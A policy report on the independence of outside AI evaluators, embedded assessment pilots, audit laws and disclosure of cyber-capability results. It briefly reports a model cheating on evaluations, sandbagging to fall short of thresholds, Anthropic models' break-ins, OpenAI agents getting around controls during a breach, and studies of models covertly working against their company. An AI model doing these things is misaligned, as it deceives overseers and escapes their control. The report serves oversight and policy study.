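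METR's critics disagree about which way its ties would bias it. Some think its staff are too friendly with the laboratories and will go easy on them. Others point to its links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risks, and expect its staff to exaggerate the danger. METR's findings are some evidence against leniency. For example, it found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations, though this would not reassure someone who expects exaggeration.

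AI companies and safety officials defend the ties by saying that the field has always been small and that former laboratory staff are well suited to the work. This explains the ties but does not make them harmless. METR could exclude people with close personal ties to a company from its work on that company, and say publicly that it has done so. This would be difficult for a small organisation, because the person it excludes may be one of very few who can do the job. A second evaluator with different backers would also help. Finding one is easier in cybersecurity than in other areas of AI testing, since many security companies have no connection with effective altruism. However, some of them sell services to AI developers, so they may have a commercial conflict of interest instead of a social one.

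### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess both its models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The proposal mostly addresses access. Amodei compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic could end METR's role whenever it liked, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

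Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories that covers more of the seven parts. It calls for evaluators who have no other significant business with the company, receive no payment that depends on their findings, and are protected from retaliation. It also calls for several evaluators at each company, with access equal to that of highly privileged employees. The letter asks companies to rely on independent evaluators but does not specify who should choose them.

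Anthropic announced an eight-week partnership with METR around the time of the pledge and left open the possibility of more work. According to *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile commentary in The Blaze, METR was to investigate the four break-ins by Anthropic's models. Such an investigation is useful, but it is much narrower than the work of a permanent team that watches training and checks every commitment.

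OpenAI announced its first group of embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which develops tools for studying the inside of models, will help monitor and debug training.

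Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. Goodfire is evidently willing to stay separate, but independently assessing a possible buyer is still awkward.

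Transluce published the terms of its agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so outsiders can judge its independence. Under these terms, Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce controls its report, subject to redactions, but cannot publish results about internal-only models. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings. The agreement therefore gives Transluce strong independence on payment, moderate independence on publication, and weak independence on choice of staff and access.

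The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (NPR report on HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

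Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dismissals give staff a reason to keep quiet about a missed alert.

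By early December, neither company had publicly shown the ongoing, employee-like access both had promised. OpenAI's pilots cover only part of a cyber risk assessment. METR and Apollo may learn whether models would attack someone without being asked to, and whether monitors would catch them doing so. None of the four is measuring how much a model helps a criminal, and, as thezvi notes, none is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policy.

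### The White House accord and audit laws

The voluntary accord that President Trump presented in late September encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI counts its pilots towards this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If they do count, a company can satisfy the accord with a six-week project, staff it has approved and access it can refuse to extend. The accord makes it more likely that some outsider will look at each company's controls, but the company can still choose, limit or drop that outsider. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, quoted by CNBC, thinks the underlying problem is who will pay for the work.

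Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. This duty makes an auditor's position more secure, because a developer that dismisses one auditor must find another. The duty alone does not determine who chooses or pays the auditor, and a company could still look for a lenient replacement. An annual audit can usefully check whether a company monitors its models and follows its own policy. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a yearly test of the best model could miss one of them. Developers would still need outside tests before major releases.

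If California's registry of auditors has entry conditions, it could exclude evaluators that own shares in a developer or have recently worked for it, and the state could remove those that break the rules. Without such conditions, the registry would be little more than a list of names. Lawmakers are still learning what AI evaluators do, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), so they may find it hard to decide who qualifies.

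Developers would have less influence over their evaluators if they paid a fee into a public fund and a regulator assigned the evaluators for fixed terms. A company could then not choose a lenient evaluator or punish a strict one by withholding the next contract. The regulator would need the legal power to give evaluators access, and it would have to exclude people with close ties to the company. It would also have few evaluators to choose from until more people can test models like Astra.

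## What should be disclosed, and to whom

Even an independent evaluator with full access to a model can be of little use to others if it cannot share its findings. But publishing everything would be reckless, because the record of a successful test can contain a working attack. A cyber assessment produces several kinds of information, and the assessor can share each kind with some people and not others.

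| Information | Recipient | Strongest reason to share | Strongest reason to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact of a test | Public | People can see which models no outsider has tested | It can reveal an unreleased product |
| Method and conditions | Other evaluators | They can spot errors and repeat the test | Developers may hear of them and prepare their models |
| Score | Public | Organisations can judge how urgently to improve their defences | Criminals learn which model is most worth misusing |
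| Test items | Other evaluators | They can find broken tasks | Every extra copy makes a leak more likely |
| Test items | Developer | It can check whether the model saw them in training | It can train the model to pass, or to fall just short |
| Transcripts | Regulator | It can check whether a success was genuine | They may contain attack steps and trade secrets |
| Vulnerabilities | Manufacturer and defenders | They can fix the flaw | The more people know, the likelier a leak before the patch is ready |
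| Vulnerabilities | Public | Users can disconnect affected systems | Attackers can strike before most users have a patch |
| Decision and reasons | Public | Voters and customers can hold the decision-maker to account | Detailed reasons can give away a secret test |

A score is usually easy to publish, but it can mislead without the transcripts. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, gives the example of an agent that books a flight, where the final booking can look correct even if the agent made a serious mistake on the way. Similarly, a score can count a hacking puzzle as solved when the model cheated. An assessor that can't publish its transcripts can still show them to another evaluator, who can check whether the successes were genuine.

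### The argument for secrecy

The case for keeping assessments secret has four premises:

1. Details of an assessment help attackers.
2. Published tests leak into training data, which makes later scores unreliable.
3. Developers and intelligence agencies give assessors models and knowledge only in confidence.
4. These harms outweigh what outsiders would contribute by checking the work.

Attackers gain most from details that include an exploit or an unpatched flaw, and much less from a success rate. Officials sometimes reply that AI can turn scattered details into something dangerous. When the Pentagon's weapons-testing office removed all its reports from its public website in 2026, an official justified the decision by saying that adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing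 reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

That reason is stronger for weapons than for AI models, because a weapons report describes flaws in equipment that soldiers depend on, while a score on a simulated network exposes no real company. Even for weapons, the reason is not conclusive. Some of the reports had been public for years, so adversaries may already have copies. The law also requires the office to post its annual reports online. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that publication helps get serious defects fixed. The office had also lost about 74% of its staff, and critics saw the removal as part of a wider retreat from oversight.

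The worry about training data is justified for test items and their solutions. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 tasks, and the answers to 20 tasks of average difficulty leak into its training data. The model would have solved about 8 of those 20 anyway, so the leak adds up to 12 and could raise its score as high as 52, which assessors would mistake for progress. This worry doesn't justify hiding test conditions, such as the number of attempts allowed or whether safeguards are off, because a model can't improve its score by memorising them. Publishing tasks also lets outsiders measure cheating, as Dreadnode did on Cybench, which anyone can download.

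Evaluators' access depends partly on confidentiality, since METR needs companies' approval to disclose their private information. But METR and UK AISI both publish findings that developers may dislike, and developers still work with them. Developers also set the confidentiality conditions, and a law can change them. The EU AI Office can demand access without promising to keep a company's bad results confidential.

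Whether the harms of disclosure outweigh the benefits of outside checks depends on what is disclosed. The other three premises justify withholding live exploits, current test items and real trade secrets, but they give almost no reason to hide who tested a model, under what conditions, or what the government decided afterwards. Outsiders have to be able to find mistakes in this process, because testers make some they don't notice, and officials and developers can have reasons to leave a known mistake uncorrected.

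### The classified American threshold

Under Executive Order 14409, the government's cyber benchmark and its threshold for a covered frontier model are secret. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, noted that the order leaves open how the government will decide which models qualify.

Officials have good reasons to keep the tasks secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to fall just short on them without making it less dangerous. Foreign intelligence services could also learn from the tasks which attacks the NSA fears, or which tools it has.

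But secrecy makes errors harder to find. Suppose the benchmark has 50 tasks, the threshold is 60%, and a configuration error makes one task in ten impossible. A model that should have solved 32 tasks (64%) would solve about 29 (58%) and avoid being designated. Other researchers would probably notice that no model ever solved those five tasks if the benchmark were public, but when it is classified, only the people who made the error and their colleagues can notice. If Budd reads the order correctly, the NSA's director, who decides on the threshold, also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, and so controls who can learn of a mistake.

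Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts this arrangement with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits. In those fields the government uses some combination of published criteria, public consultation and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine. The Associated Press makes a similar comparison with car crash tests, whose results the government publishes.

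Car crash tests are a good precedent for publishing criteria and results, but not for publishing the tasks. A manufacturer that redesigns a car to do well in a crash test usually ends up with a safer car, whereas a developer that trains a model on leaked hacking tasks only makes the score meaningless.

The government could describe the threshold in words without revealing much sensitive information. OpenAI already publishes its definitions of "High" and "Critical", which don't explain how to hack. The NSA could publish how many models it has assessed and how many qualified. If every model qualified, or none did, Congress would have reason to ask whether the threshold was useful.

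### CAISI's halted reports

CAISI used to publish much of its work. On 1 May 2026 it released an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Four days later it announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but White House officials told it to take the announcement down, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The article, first published in the Wall Street Journal on 9 June, also reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the executive order. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally.

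On 26 June Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. On 23 July, six weeks after the reported halt, CAISI and UK AISI published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3. The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, although Budd had written two months earlier. On 8 November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing.

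The halt was therefore not complete, and officials have not publicly explained the exception. Kimi K3 is Chinese, so officials may have been willing to publish the weaknesses of foreign models but not the abilities of American ones. One report is too little evidence of such a policy, though. UK AISI may also have wanted to publish, and the assessment would have been much less useful once Moonshot released the model's weights.

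The reasons for the halt are also uncertain. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* links it to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal's unnamed sources described a struggle within the administration over who controls model evaluation. Concern about misuse can justify cutting dangerous details from a report, but it is a weak reason to withhold every report, because a comparison of scores contains no attack instructions.

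Officials presented the halt to CAISI's regular publication as temporary. They said in early August that they had finished the framework for voluntary testing on time, but three months later CAISI had not resumed regular publication. Because the pause was set to last until "implementation" ended, officials could extend it for as long as they liked. A fixed end date would have forced them either to let CAISI publish again or to give a new reason for the halt.

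### Zero Energy with its faults

In November, UK AISI published its Zero Energy results along with the conditions that made the range easier than intended, including the router error. If AISI had reported only that GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network in all twelve runs, readers could reasonably have concluded that the model can break into a company with up-to-date systems from outside. Because AISI disclosed these conditions, the NCSC could warn organisations the same day without making that claim.

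Publishing the results helped defenders more than attackers, because many defenders needed a reason to patch within hours instead of weeks. The strongest objection is that criminals could learn from the results which model to jailbreak or steal, and that a typical run costs only $168. But OpenAI released the model the same month, and capable attackers would soon have discovered what it could do.

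Even so, readers have to take AISI's account partly on trust, because outsiders can't rule out further faults like the router error without examining the range or the transcripts. AISI could let a few outside specialists inspect both, then publish any corrections they recommend.

### The unnamed cryptographic weaknesses

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA issued a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, passwords and stored files secret. They said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". In consultation with those companies, the agencies assessed that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it, and they urged faster upgrades. They did not name the affected algorithms or give specific timelines or technical requirements, as The Paypers (2026)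 noted.

The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that even future quantum computers should be unable to solve. It listed several older methods to find and remove, including some in wide use by websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA did not claim anyone had broken these methods, and that none of them is approved for such networks anyway. The list is therefore weak evidence of what the companies found.

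Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a cryptographic discovery of its own. Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum method for attacking some of the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic said the method beats existing ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses. The company had shown drafts to the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publication.

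Because the papers were public, specialists could judge them. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell University said an attack would need an unrealistic amount of computing power, and Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the adopted standards, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. But only a small group can judge the discoveries behind the government's warning. An American official said these were different from Anthropic's published work but declined to name the companies involved, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

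There is a serious case for withholding the name of a vulnerable encryption algorithm as well as the attack method. A manufacturer can patch a server in days, but replacing an encryption algorithm across the internet takes years. Attackers who knew which algorithm was vulnerable could use their own AI models to search for the weakness, and might rediscover the attack long before most organisations had upgraded.

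Withholding details makes it harder for organisations to decide what to replace first. A rural hospital can't tell whether the weakness affects its patient records, the signatures on its software updates, or neither. Delay matters too because, the NSA warns, adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Some companies know more. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been briefed on something that was "a big deal" but could not give all the details yet, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

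Secrecy also works only if the companies can keep the secret. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility of hackers stealing such algorithms from AI developers, several of which had security failures in 2026. Attackers might then have the method before most defenders know which systems to fix.

The agencies were probably right to withhold the method, and may have been right to withhold the algorithm's name for a time. They had less reason to withhold a date for further disclosure. They could also have asked independent cryptographers to confirm publicly that the threat was not immediate, since the companies they consulted had made the discoveries and sell the models used to make them.

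### What developers must publish

Developers began publishing system cards by choice, and California has now made part of their content compulsory. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When a company with annual revenue above $500 million releases such a model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can include this information in a system card, and it must also publish its safety policy.

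The law covers only part of a cyber risk assessment. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also act without meaningful human oversight. The risk from a model that helped ransomware gangs take an extra $20 million a year from small hospitals would fall outside this definition, both because each attack is too small and because people direct the attacks.

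Companies can remove material from the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers at least know that something is missing, and an investigator can ask for the full version later.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles the Californian law but allows only 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. The EU's Code of Practice gives its signatories five days to tell the AI Office about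 a serious cybersecurity breach.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows a gap in these duties. Most of the incidents California lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's agents got around controls, but lawyers could argue about whether they deceived anyone, so California might have had no right to a report on one of the most serious incidents of the year.

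The California and New York deadlines also start only when the company knows about an incident. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity six days after the breach ended, so even a 72-hour rule would not have produced an early warning. Reporting rules work better alongside a duty to monitor, because otherwise a company can have less to report simply by monitoring its models less.

California keeps incident reports confidential, and from 2027 its emergency office will publish an anonymized annual summary. Confidentiality encourages companies to be frank, but other developers could wait a year for a lesson they need within days. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily published much more, including the alerts that OpenAI's staff had missed. But a company that reports voluntarily chooses what to include and when, and may choose differently when an incident is more embarrassing.

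### Between secrecy and full publication

Security researchers have long delayed publishing the details of vulnerabilities. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Assessors can similarly publish test items once models have solved them all. Delay works only if the assessor sets the release date or condition in advance and someone else can tell when it has been met.

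Publishing only a summary of results keeps the details private, but a summary can be too thin to interpret. For example, "The model showed limited cyber capability" could describe a weak model or a weak test. A summary can be useful without helping attackers much if it gives the model version, the number of attempts, the token budget, which safeguards were on, whether anyone defended the target, and any known faults in the test.

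An assessor can also publish its criteria and some sample tasks while keeping the rest secret. If it publishes 100 of its 200 tasks, chosen at random, a model that solves 60 of the public tasks but only 40 of the secret ones has probably seen some of the answers. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

Officials could change a secret threshold after seeing a test result. They can rule this out by publishing a hash of the document that contains the threshold before they test a model. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text produces a different code. Officials should add a long random string to the document before hashing it, because otherwise outsiders could compute the code for every possible threshold and find the one that matches. A reviewer who later sees the document can check that it is the original, but the hash doesn't show that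 the threshold was sensible.

Only someone with a security clearance can check the NSA's classified assessments. The Federation of American Scientists would give this work to federally funded research centres, and the congressional intelligence committees could do some of it too. Cleared reviewers can't tell the public what they saw, so citizens have to trust them instead of the NSA. That is still an improvement if the reviewers are independent of the agency and can publish how many faults they found and whether the NSA corrected them.
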